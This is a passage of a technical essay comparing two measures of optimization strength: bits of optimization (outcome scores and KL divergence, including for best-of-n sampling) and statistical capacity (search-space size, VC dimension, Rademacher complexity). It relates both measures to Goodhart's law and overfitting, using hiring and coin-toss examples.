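# Bits of optimization and statistical capacity: two measures of how strongly a system optimizes

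## Proxies, search and the question of how to measure optimization

Optimization is a search for an option that does well by some measure. The options may be job applicants, rocket designs or settings of the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Very often nobody can measure what they want, so the search has to use a substitute score. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. "Goodhart's law" is now the common name for whatever goes wrong when people optimize a substitute.

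According to most accounts of the law, the trouble grows as optimization gets stronger, but they are less clear about what "stronger" means. Optimization strength could be measured in two ways. Bits of optimization measure how unlikely it would be to get a result at least as good without optimization. Search-space size measures how many options the search could have returned, and statistical capacity refines this by measuring how flexible that set of options is.

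### A hiring test

An employer wants to hire someone who will do a job well. Job performance is the *target*, or true objective. The employer cannot see it in advance, so they give every applicant a test and hire the top scorer. The test score is the *proxy*. An applicant's *proxy error* is their score minus their true performance, with both on the same scale.

Suppose that performance among applicants follows a bell curve around 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that the test adds an independent error, zero on average, with the same spread. Half of any applicant's lead over the average is then, in expectation, luck. The expected results for the person hired are these:

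| Applicants | Test score | True performance | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 23 |

The test is unbiased for a typical applicant, but it overrates the top scorer, and more so when there are more applicants. The rise in the last column is *Goodhart divergence*, the growth in the expected proxy error of the chosen option as optimization increases. Even so, the employer gets a much better hire from a thousand applicants than from ten.

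*Overoptimization* is the stronger case, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true value falls. Suppose one applicant in 200 has bought the test questions, and that these applicants score 110 but perform at 40. With ten applicants, there is probably no cheat, and the top scorer's expected performance is about 60. With a hundred, it is about 57. With a thousand, the top scorer is almost certainly a cheat, and expected performance drops to about 40, which is lower than if the employer had chosen an applicant at random.

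A measure that predicts divergence may fail to predict overoptimization, because divergence depends on the size of the chosen option's error, while overoptimization depends on whether large errors come at the expense of true value.

Writers draw the line between mild and severe cases in different places. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, keep only the top fraction of options by the measure, and ask whether measure and goal still correlate among those. They call it the weak law when the correlation has disappeared, so that further optimization is useless, and the strong law when it has turned negative, so that further optimization does harm. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, sets a stricter standard and reserves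 "the strong version of Goodhart's law" for cases where the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimized. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "overoptimization" more broadly, even for cases where true preference merely levels off. For comparing measures of optimization, it is more useful to reserve the term for an actual fall in true value, because a proxy that rises while the target stays level already counts as divergence.

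Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. In regressional effects, which they regard as unavoidable with any inexact proxy, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as in the table. In extremal effects, very high scores come from a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal effects, someone intervenes on the score or its causes and breaks the link, as when coaching in test technique raises scores without improving ability. In adversarial effects, people with goals of their own exploit the measure, like the buyers of the test questions.

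### Overfitting as a Goodhart effect

Machine learning has a well-studied example of the same problem. A learning algorithm searches a *hypothesis class*, the set of functions it could output, for one that does well on a finite sample of examples. Its users want good performance on new examples, so the score on the sample is a proxy. The difference between that score and the score on new data is the *generalization gap*, and a model with a large gap has overfitted.

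If ten examples are labelled by tossing a fair coin, a learner with one rule, fixed in advance, will get about five labels right. A learner with 1,024 rules, one for each possible way of labelling the ten examples, will always find a rule that gets all ten right. On new tosses, either learner is right half the time. The expected gap between the proxy score, which is accuracy on the ten examples, and accuracy on new tosses is therefore zero for the first learner and 50 percentage points for the second.

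Real training often involves more than one substitution, as in Sohl-Dickstein's example of an image classifier. The researcher cares about accuracy on a standard set of test images but is not allowed to train on them, so the model is trained on other images. Accuracy is also awkward to optimize because it does not vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so the researcher optimizes a smoother quantity instead. At first, the proxy and the goal improve together. Once training has exploited what the two have in common, only the proxy improves, and with further training performance on the goal often gets worse.

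Strictly, overfitting refers to the gap and doesn't imply an absolute decline, as Sohl-Dickstein notes. The optimizer's curse, the statistical effect behind the hiring table, is similarly limited. It says that the option with the best estimate tends to be overestimated, which explains why the gap grows (divergence) but not why the goal would ever get worse (overoptimization).

Learning theory appeals to people who worry about proxies in general because it offers guarantees in advance. One measure of a function class's statistical capacity is its VC dimension, roughly the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. If capacity is low enough for the size of the sample, then with high probability the gap between performance on the sample and on new data is small for every function in the class at once, and so for whichever function the algorithm picks, however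 hard or cleverly it searched. No comparable guarantee exists for school league tables or sales targets. Sohl-Dickstein urges scientists to build formal bridges from results on overfitting to economics, political science and management. He suggests, half in jest, using a bound from learning theory to work out how much power unions should have if the aim is to maximize workers' wealth, and admits that the problem is neither easy nor yet well formed.

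More recently, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the standard breakdown of a trained model's shortfall from the best possible function into approximation error (the class may not contain that function), estimation error (the sample only approximates the world) and optimization error (the algorithm stops short of the best fit). It adds the mismatch between the stated objective and what the developers intended. Because nobody can locate in advance the point at which these discrepancies become harmful, it concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. The breakdown is sound, but the conclusion is less secure, because not knowing what form an error takes does not show that the form is harmful. A limit on optimization also needs a unit of measurement, and there is no settled choice of unit.

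Classical bounds on overfitting do not automatically apply to proxies in general. They cover sampling error. In the textbook setting, the training examples are drawn at random from the same source as future ones, so adding examples reduces the error. But a hiring test that rewards self-confidence will keep rewarding it however many questions the employer adds. Applying the bounds to this kind of error requires an assumption about where proxy errors come from. In the textbook setting, random sampling provides that assumption.

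Even within learning, the number of functions a model can represent does not alone determine how badly it overfits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that the theory built on VC dimension long seemed to have solved the problem of overfitting, until very large networks fitted their training data perfectly and still did well on new data. Sohl-Dickstein shows the same pattern in a toy experiment, fitting models of three sizes to the same ten points. The model with 4 parameters had too few to hit the points and traced a smooth curve near them. The one with 10 parameters had just enough to hit all ten, but swung to extremes everywhere else. The one with 10,000 parameters hit all ten and stayed smooth in between. His list of remedies for overfitting therefore includes both shrinking a model and enlarging it.

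### Baselines, bits and KL divergence

The rival measure starts with a *baseline distribution*, the probabilities of the possible outcomes if no optimization took place. For the employer, this might be drawing a name from a hat. A result that only one draw in eight would match or beat represents 3 bits of optimization, since 8 is 2³, and each further bit halves the probability. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent selections multiply, so their bits add. A one-in-eight selection followed by an independent one-in-four selection is a one-in-32 selection, or 5 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 3 bits are about 2.08 nats.

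That calculation concerns a single result. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares whole distributions: it is the average log ratio between the probabilities after optimization and those of the baseline, where the average runs over the outcomes as they now occur. Drawing from a hat, the employer hires someone from the top quarter of scorers one time in four. After a quick look at the results, suppose the employer hires from the top quarter three times in four, still choosing at random within each group. The probability of a top-quarter hire has tripled, for a log ratio of 1.58 bits. The probability of any other hire has fallen to a third, for a log ratio of −1.58. The average is

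$$0.75 \times 1.58 - 0.25 \times 1.58 \approx 0.79 \text{ bits},$$

or about 0.55 nats. An employer who always hired from the top quarter would reach 2 bits.

This sum does not include job performance, so an employer who favoured the quarter of applicants with the largest feet to the same degree would also get 0.79 bits. KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the outcomes, and predicting anything about the target requires a further assumption about the proxy. Researchers still use KL divergence widely. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fixes the amount of optimization as a budget of KL divergence.

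The simplest optimizer with a definite baseline is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* options from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the hiring table. The method is crude, but it can compete with more elaborate training. In OpenAI's WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat a model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-*n* sampling using a sample space, a probability distribution over that space, a true objective and a proxy objective. Both measures of optimization can be built from this set-up, because the sample space has a size and the distribution determines how improbable each result is.

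### How the two measures met

The idea of applying capacity to Goodhart's law in general came up in an informal online discussion of regularization, the practice of penalizing complicated models to prevent overfitting. One participant doubted that regularization would help with Goodhart's law, because it involves people who actively work against a system's designer, and simple rules may be easier for them to exploit. Another replied that when someone optimizes over a small set of options, a high proxy score is good evidence of high true value. A larger set allows better proxy scores, but at some point they become less reliable evidence of true value, whatever causes the errors. For example, an employer should expect more trouble the more widely it advertises a job, though the participant acknowledged other influences, such as whether applicants know the criteria.

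But wider advertising both enlarges the set of options and, if the employer still hires the top scorer, makes the hire more exceptional relative to a random applicant. Going from ten applicants to a thousand multiplies the pool by a hundred and adds about 6.6 bits of selection, so either change could explain the growing error in the hiring table. Separating the two explanations would require an employer who attracts a thousand applicants but gives their scores very little weight.

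In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the four-way classification, asked other alignment researchers how Goodhart's law interacts with gradient descent, which improves a neural network through many small steps, each in the direction that most improves its score. He had usually pictured optimization as random sampling, with *n* bits meaning the best of 2<sup>n</sup> sampled points, but had come to doubt that this picture suited most real optimizers. He thought human approval might be a good guide to rocket designs found by random sampling but a bad guide to designs that local search had shaped to win approval. To test this, he proposed collecting points that reached the same proxy score by the two routes and comparing their true values. Points with equal proxy scores are equally improbable under random sampling, so if their true values differ by route, bits of optimization leave out something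 that affects true value. Some colleagues soon ran a version of the test on small neural networks.

Another reply answered the question about bits in terms of statistical capacity. It considered the special case in which the proxy is a network's error on its training data and the target is its error on all the data it might meet. For this case, it cited the classical tools of VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a class can fit random labels. It also warned that the VC dimension of a typical network is far too large to explain how few examples the network needs. The exchange left open how to convert between bits and capacity. Can the same search count as strong by one measure and weak by the other? If so, which measure predicts how far the proxy and target diverge?

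## Bits of optimization: how improbably good the result is

Answering either question requires an exact definition of bits, because researchers use the word for two quantities. One is a score for a single result, based on its rank among the results that might have occurred without optimization. The other is KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution of results with the distribution without optimization. The two can differ by more than 2 bits for the same search.

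### A score for a single result

In *Optimization*, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an optimizer's power by how small a fraction of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it produces. His example was a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms make a vehicle, and fewer still make one at least as good as a Corolla. An optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that makes up one in a million of the possibilities, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million.

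A month later he set out the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes and may contain ties, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, they can all have the same weight. Add up the weight of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one reached, divide by the total weight, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If the weights are baseline probabilities, the score of an outcome *x* is

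$$-\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the baseline probability of doing at least this well is 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth-best 1 and the worst 0. If the top two outcomes had a combined baseline probability of only 1/100, the second-best would score 6.6 bits.

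The same result can score differently under different orderings. In the hiring example, about 0.06% of applicants would score 96 or more on the test, so the person hired from a thousand applicants has an outcome score of about 10.8 bits when applicants are ranked by test score. That person's expected performance is 73, which about 1% of applicants would match or beat, so ranking by performance gives only 6.5 bits. A measure of how hard somebody has optimized a proxy therefore has to rank outcomes by that proxy.

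A single result also reflects luck. Somebody who wins a fair lottery gets as many bits as somebody who rigged it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay therefore suggested averaging the score over all the results an optimizer might produce, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the optimization power of an action in the same way. The reader also wanted to avoid a score that grows with repetition. A machine that solves an eight-state puzzle twice earns 3 bits each time, or 6 in total, but it's no stronger than it was after the first puzzle.

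### A score for a distribution

KL divergence, which OpenAI uses to measure how much a proxy has been optimized, does not require a preference ordering. With eight equally likely outcomes, as before, a process that always produces the worst one has a KL divergence of 3 bits from the baseline but an outcome score of 0. A process that changes nothing has a KL divergence of 0 but an average outcome score of 1.09 bits, because random draws are sometimes good and no outcome can score below zero.

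The KL divergence and the outcome score agree for a simple filter. Suppose someone samples from the baseline until they get an option in a fixed set *A* of acceptable options, and keeps that option. This multiplies the probability of every option in *A* by 1/*P*(*A*) and sets the probability of every other option to zero. The log ratio is the same for every result that can occur, so the KL divergence is −log *P*(*A*). If the ordering distinguishes only acceptable options from unacceptable ones, *P*(*A*) is also the baseline probability of doing at least as well as any accepted option, so the outcome score is −log *P*(*A*) too.

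An employer who hires the first applicant from the top quarter, with no preference within that quarter, gets 2 bits by either measure. If the ordering also ranks people within the top quarter, the KL divergence stays at 2 bits, but with a large pool the average outcome score rises to 3.44. Most people hired this way are well above the bar, which raises their outcome scores even though the employer made no effort to achieve it.

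### Both versions for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling has no fixed bar, so the calculation takes a little more work. Replace each option's proxy score with its rank *u*, the share of the baseline that scores lower. If there are no ties, an ordinary draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws ranks below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *u<sup>n</sup>*. Differentiating gives a density of *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, also give for the best of *n* draws from a uniform baseline. Because the baseline density of *u* is 1, this is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

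$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} \text{ nats}.$$

The second step uses the fact that ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n* draws, which follows from integrating *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> ln *u* from 0 to 1.

For *n* = 64, the result is 3.17 nats, or 4.58 bits. This is less than ln *n* (6 bits here), which, as OpenAI observes, one might have guessed because best-of-*n* does something like taking the top 1/*n* of the baseline. Selection is less precise than that, since the best of 64 draws falls outside the top 64th of the baseline about 36% of the time.

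The outcome score of an option with rank *u* is −ln(1 − *u*) nats, since 1 − *u* is the share of the baseline that does at least as well. For an ordinary draw, the probability that this score exceeds *t* is e<sup>−*t*</sup>. In other words, the score has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that never ages. The outcome score of the best of *n* draws is the largest of *n* such lifetimes. If somebody switches on *n* bulbs together, the first failure comes after an average of 1/*n*, the next after a further 1/(*n* − 1), and so on, until a single bulb is left and lasts for another 1. The expected outcome score is therefore

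$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \text{ nats}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same exponential variables to derive the KL formula. In bits, the two versions compare as follows:

| Draws (*n*) | KL divergence | Expected outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
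| 64 | 4.58 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 10.80 |

A single draw, with no selection, scores 1.44 bits on average, so a low outcome score is not evidence of optimization. The difference between the columns widens to about 2.28 bits as *n* grows. When *n* is large, each doubling of *n* adds only about 1 bit to both measures, so large amounts of optimization by this method require a very large number of samples. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 samples to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats, roughly where the true objective began to fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization.

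Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL formula is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite, though papers on language models often treat it as exact. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the better answer. Best-of-*n* returns 1 unless every draw is 0, so the probability of a 1 is 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The KL divergence can't exceed 1 bit, because even a model that always returned 1 would be only 1 bit from the baseline. For *n* = 64, however, the formula gives 4.58 bits, because its value rises with every extra draw, even though draws after the first 1 can't improve the result.

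The formula works well when the *n* draws are unlikely to include the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a baseline probability above *δ*, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)*δ* nats. With 64 draws and no output more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 nats. Long answers from a language model often meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

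### The choice of baseline

A result's number of bits depends on the baseline it is compared with. The Corolla scores extremely high against random arrangements of its atoms, but far lower against other working vehicles that could be built from the same atoms. If all options are weighted equally, even adding worthless ones to the space raises the score.

Yudkowsky answers that the measure should describe each outcome's default probability, meaning how probable it would be without optimization. One reader of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post tested this by comparing getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. If every possible state of the world has equal weight, having a taco scores the same in both places. Default probabilities correct this, because tacos rarely turn up in deserts. But the reader argued that finding the right default probabilities is then nearly the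 whole problem, since they must already reflect what makes some tasks harder than others.

The difficulty is smaller in some settings, such as best-of-*n* sampling from a language model, where the baseline is the model's ordinary output and anyone with access to the model can sample it. Also, as long as the preference ordering stays the same, a better result never scores fewer bits than a worse one, whatever the baseline. A change of baseline can reverse the order of two KL divergences, however, since moving the baseline closer to one distribution may move it further from another.

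The size of the score still matters for predicting Goodhart divergence. Suppose an applicant's test score would put them in the top 1% of the whole workforce, but only the top tenth of the workforce applied. The applicant scores 6.6 bits against the workforce and 3.3 bits against the other applicants. If a recruiter used the same test to screen the workforce, the screening had already selected for lucky errors, and the 3.3-bit figure leaves out half of the optimization. If the top tenth applied because they were better at the job, the way the pool formed didn't select for lucky errors. The employer needs to know how the pool formed before choosing a baseline.

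### How much better the result is

In *How to measure optimisation power*, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012) objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits than the human one but is only slightly better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear such an AI.

Several readers replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a flaw in the measure. If solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, a single bit is enough to get within 0.01 of the maximum. Another hundred bits can add at most 0.01, however capable the optimizer is. In the hiring example, going from 10 applicants to 100 adds about 3.3 bits to the expected outcome score and 13 points to the winner's test score. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about the same number of bits but only 11 points.

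An advantage of using ranks alone is that the bits are the same whether an investor picks the option with the highest payoff in dollars or the highest logarithm of the payoff, since the choice is the same either way. But whether one option is only slightly better than another depends on the scale. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would give more credit for a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best. They tried weighting outcomes by how far their value exceeds that of the worst one, but dropped the idea because the result depended on the worst outcome even if it had no chance of happening.

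In their reply, the readers defend bits as a measure of selection but concede that bits alone don't give the size of the proxy error, which is what matters for Goodhart's law. This error is measured on the same scale as the proxy and the target. Converting bits into an expected error requires knowing how scores and errors are distributed in the baseline, especially how large the errors are among the highest-scoring options.

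### Trials and effort

The definition also doesn't account for the number of attempts, the time or the computing power that a search uses. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that the best algorithm by this standard will usually be an exhaustive search, which tries everything. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code could produce one. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. There are many more pleasant songs, so producing one scores fewer bits, even though it seems far harder.

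Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the short program at once, but that it would be the harder one for a searcher who could only submit random sequences and learn whether they passed. He thought the impressiveness of a solution was a more complicated idea that should be built on top of optimization power. His earlier essay had suggested measuring intelligence, which he regarded as efficient optimization, by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

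Armstrong thought that the original measure already took resources into account, because it scores what a system achieves in practice. If an AI has a year to produce something and spends it on an exhaustive search that never finishes, it scores zero. His critic answered that the same algorithm would then have one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong accepted this, and said that the score belongs to the whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to the algorithm alone. This makes the measure consistent, but a bit count for one system does not carry over to the same program on a faster computer.

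Leaving effort out is reasonable if the aim is to predict proxy error. The error is the same whether an employer finds the top scorer by sorting a spreadsheet or by reading every test paper twice. Effort and bits can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI describes best-of-*n* as using KL divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning, but computing power less efficiently once the KL divergence is large. A bit count also leaves out the method of search, which might be a mistake, as Garrabrant suspected in the case of rocket designs.

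### What the observer knows

Yudkowsky also described the outcome score as how surprised someone would be by a result if they believed no optimizer was present. Surprise depends on what people know. He pointed out that humans tend to give little credit to a solution that is obvious to them but very hard for a chimpanzee to find, because they treat their own ability as the starting point.

A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post objected that if somebody writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up, the result doesn't surprise them, so by this reasoning the algorithm is no longer optimizing. Somebody who knew everything would see no optimizers at all. Alex Altair, who has also worked on formal accounts of optimization, replied that the score uses the probabilities that would apply if there were no optimizer. Learning that an optimizer exists, or how it works,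 removes the surprise but doesn't change those probabilities.

Suppose that without heating, a room would be within half a degree of 20°C on one winter day in sixteen. If closer to 20°C is better, a thermostat that brings the room to exactly half a degree away achieves 4 bits. An engineer who knows every detail of the thermostat will confidently predict the temperature, but should still calculate 4 bits, because the baseline is the unheated room. The score falls to nearly zero only if the engineer mistakenly includes the thermostat in the baseline.

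A surprisingly good result is not always evidence of an optimizer. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a setting where we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The observer has to compare the result's probability with an optimizer and without one, and the outcome score covers only the case without one.

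Altair's reply is convincing when people can say what would have happened without the optimizer. They can find out by switching off a thermostat, or by setting *n* to 1 in best-of-*n* sampling. A baseline is much harder to define for a national economy, because removing everyone who pursues a goal would leave no economy.

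## Search-space size and statistical capacity: how much could have been chosen

Unlike bits of optimization, search-space size depends only on what a search could have returned, not on what it did return. The simplest measure is the number of options, *N*, or its base-2 logarithm, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one option. A choice among 1,024 options is therefore a 10-bit choice. If the baseline gives every option the same probability, log₂ *N* is also the most bits of optimization any search can achieve. Choosing the second-best of eight options gives 2 bits of optimization, while the search space still measures 3 bits.

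### A bound for finite classes

The same logarithm appears in the guarantee that learning theory offers for a finite hypothesis class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive it by combining two standard results, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Take a single rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, and *m* examples drawn independently from the same source as future ones. The rule's accuracy on the sample is an average of *m* ones and zeros, and the expected value of that average is the rule's accuracy on new data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average misses its expected value by more than *ε*:

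$$P\big(|\text{sample accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and *ε* = 0.03, the right-hand side is about 3 in 100 million.

This doesn't yet cover a rule picked because it did well on the sample, since picking the top scorer favours rules that scored well by luck. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With a million rules, the probability that any of them has a generalization gap above 0.03 is therefore at most a million times 3 in 100 million, or about 3%. So with at least 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.03 for all million rules, including whichever one the learner picks.

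For *N* rules and an acceptable failure probability *δ*, setting *N* × 2e<sup>−2*mε*²</sup> equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound grows slowly:

| Rules (*N*) | log₂ *N* | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.023 |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.030 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 0.040 |

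With a hundred times as many examples, every gap in the table would be a tenth as large. To keep the gap at 0.03, a learner needs about 385 more examples each time the number of rules doubles.

The bound also limits how much true accuracy the learner can lose by choosing the rule with the highest score. If every rule's score is within 0.03 of its true accuracy, the winner's true accuracy is at most 0.03 below its score. The winner scores at least as high as the most accurate rule, whose score is at most 0.03 below its own true accuracy. The winner is therefore at most 0.06 less accurate than the best rule in the class, however hard the learner optimizes.

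The bound is weak for small samples. In the earlier coin-tossing example, with 1,024 rules and ten examples, it allows a gap of 0.73, while the expected gap was 0.50.

### Classes with infinitely many members

According to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), Bagnall and Stewart produced a computer-checked proof of the finite-class bound in 2019 and used it to certify the performance of small neural networks. But the bound doesn't cover most modern model classes, because a model with even one continuously adjustable number belongs to a class with infinitely many members, and the formula then gives an infinite gap.

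Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a workaround. A computer that stores each number in 64 binary digits can represent at most 2<sup>64</sup> values, so a class with one adjustable number has at most 2<sup>64</sup> members in practice. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.049. As they point out, though, the bound depends on how the machine stores numbers. With 32 digits it would be 0.036, although the learning problem is the same. With 64 digits and more than about 450 adjustable numbers, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because no gap in accuracy can be larger than 1.

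Counting the different ways the class can label the examples works better. Suppose an employer uses records of past applicants to learn a cut-off score, and will hire everyone who scores above it. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs. But if 10,000 past applicants all had different scores, the cut-offs can divide them in only 10,001 ways, because each division depends only on how many applicants score above the cut-off, from 0 to 10,000.

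*VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1970, builds on this idea. A class *shatters* a set of examples if its members can label the set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any single applicant, but no cut-off accepts the lower scorer of two and rejects the higher. If the employer instead hires everyone between two limits, the VC dimension is 2, because no such rule accepts the lowest and highest of three applicants and rejects the one in the middle. If there are two tests and the employer sets a lower and an upper limit on each, the VC dimension is 4.

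In these examples, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable numbers in the rule, but that is not true in general. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* describes a class of rules that label each point *x* by the sign of sin(*ωx*). The only adjustable number is the sine wave's frequency *ω*, yet the VC dimension is infinite. For any number of points, one can choose positions where adjusting *ω* can produce every possible set of labels.

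For example, setting *ω* to 101π labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 plus, minus, plus. The values of *ωx* are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. A sine wave repeats every 2π, so 10.1π has the same sine as 0.1π, and the three sines are positive, negative and positive. Setting *ω* to 1011π gives minus, plus, minus instead. The decimal digits of *ω*/π store the labels. After the final 1 is skipped, the digits are read from right to left, with 0 meaning plus and 1 meaning minus. Because *ω* can have as many digits as needed, the same method works with further points at 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on.

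Shattering *k* points takes at least 2<sup>*k*</sup> different functions, so the VC dimension of a class of *N* functions is at most log₂ *N*. On a 64-bit computer, the trick therefore cannot work for more than 64 points. The VC dimension can also be much smaller than log₂ *N*. For example, a million different cut-offs make a search space of about 20 bits, but their VC dimension is 1.

A finite VC dimension, *d*, is enough for a guarantee like the one for finite classes. Once *m* is larger than *d* + 1, the class can label *m* examples in at most (e*m*/*d*)<sup>*d*</sup> ways. For *d* = 10 and 10,000 examples, that is about 10<sup>34</sup> labellings, out of roughly 10<sup>3010</sup> conceivable ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, up to constant factors, the number of examples needed to keep every gap below *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*, whatever the source of the data, is

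$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a class has infinite VC dimension, no single number of examples is enough to learn it from every data source. For any *m*, the class shatters some set of 2*m* points, so even after the learner sees the labels of *m* of them, every labelling of the other *m* is still possible.

### Fitting coin tosses

VC dimension is defined by the set of examples that the class can label most freely, even if real data never look like that. *Rademacher complexity* can instead use the examples the learner actually has. Toss a fair coin for each example and write down +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the tosses, and average its agreement over all possible sequences of tosses:

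$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the toss for example *x<sub>i</sub>*. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends it as often easier to calculate with than VC dimension when something is known about the data or the way of scoring errors.

For rules that answer +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity is 0 if the class contains a single rule and 1 if the class can fit any labels, like the two learners in the coin-tossing example. If the best rule matches 51% of the tosses on average, the complexity is 0.02, because 51% agreement minus 49% disagreement is 2%. For such rules, the expected gap in accuracy is at most the expected Rademacher complexity, or 2 percentage points here. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if a class can't fit random noise well, its performance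 on a sample is a reliable guide to its true performance.

Near-duplicate options add to the number of options but barely raise Rademacher complexity. If a million unrelated rules each label 10,000 examples as if by their own coin tosses, the best of them will match about 52.4% of a new sequence of tosses, for a complexity of 0.049. The best of the infinitely many cut-offs will match only about 50.8%, for a complexity of 0.016. Cut-offs of 70 and 70.1 disagree only about applicants who scored between the two, so if one fits the tosses badly, so does the other.

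Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that even adding every weighted average of the existing functions leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because an average can't match the tosses better than the best function in it. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) relies on this property for its bounds. Another way to discount duplicates is to use a *covering number*, the smallest number of representatives such that every option lies within a chosen distance of one of them.

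### The argument from capacity to optimization power

People who use capacity as a general measure of optimization power extend this reasoning from rules and samples to any options and any proxy. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on AI alignment, applies it to policies an AI might follow and argues that the more policies a search covers, the higher the average error of the one it selects. The argument needs three premises.

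The number of options predicts the size of the error only if each option has its own error and those errors have a similar spread. If a test gives every applicant five extra points, choosing from a larger pool doesn't increase the error. Arbital gives an example where the spreads differ. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Somebody who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about 90% of the time and overestimate its value by more than $100 on average. If all ten estimates were as precise as the first five, the average overestimate would be about $2, even though the number of options is the same.

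The argument also assumes that the largest error grows with the number of options. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the largest is about 15 on average among ten options, 32 among a thousand and 49 among a million. For a large number of options *N*, it grows roughly in proportion to the square root of ln *N*, as in the finite-class bound. But this assumes that each option's error is drawn independently from the same distribution. Near-copies of existing options have almost the same errors, so adding them barely raises the largest error. If errors have a fixed maximum, the largest error stops growing once it is close to that maximum. If they are heavy-tailed, it grows much faster than in the bell-curve case.

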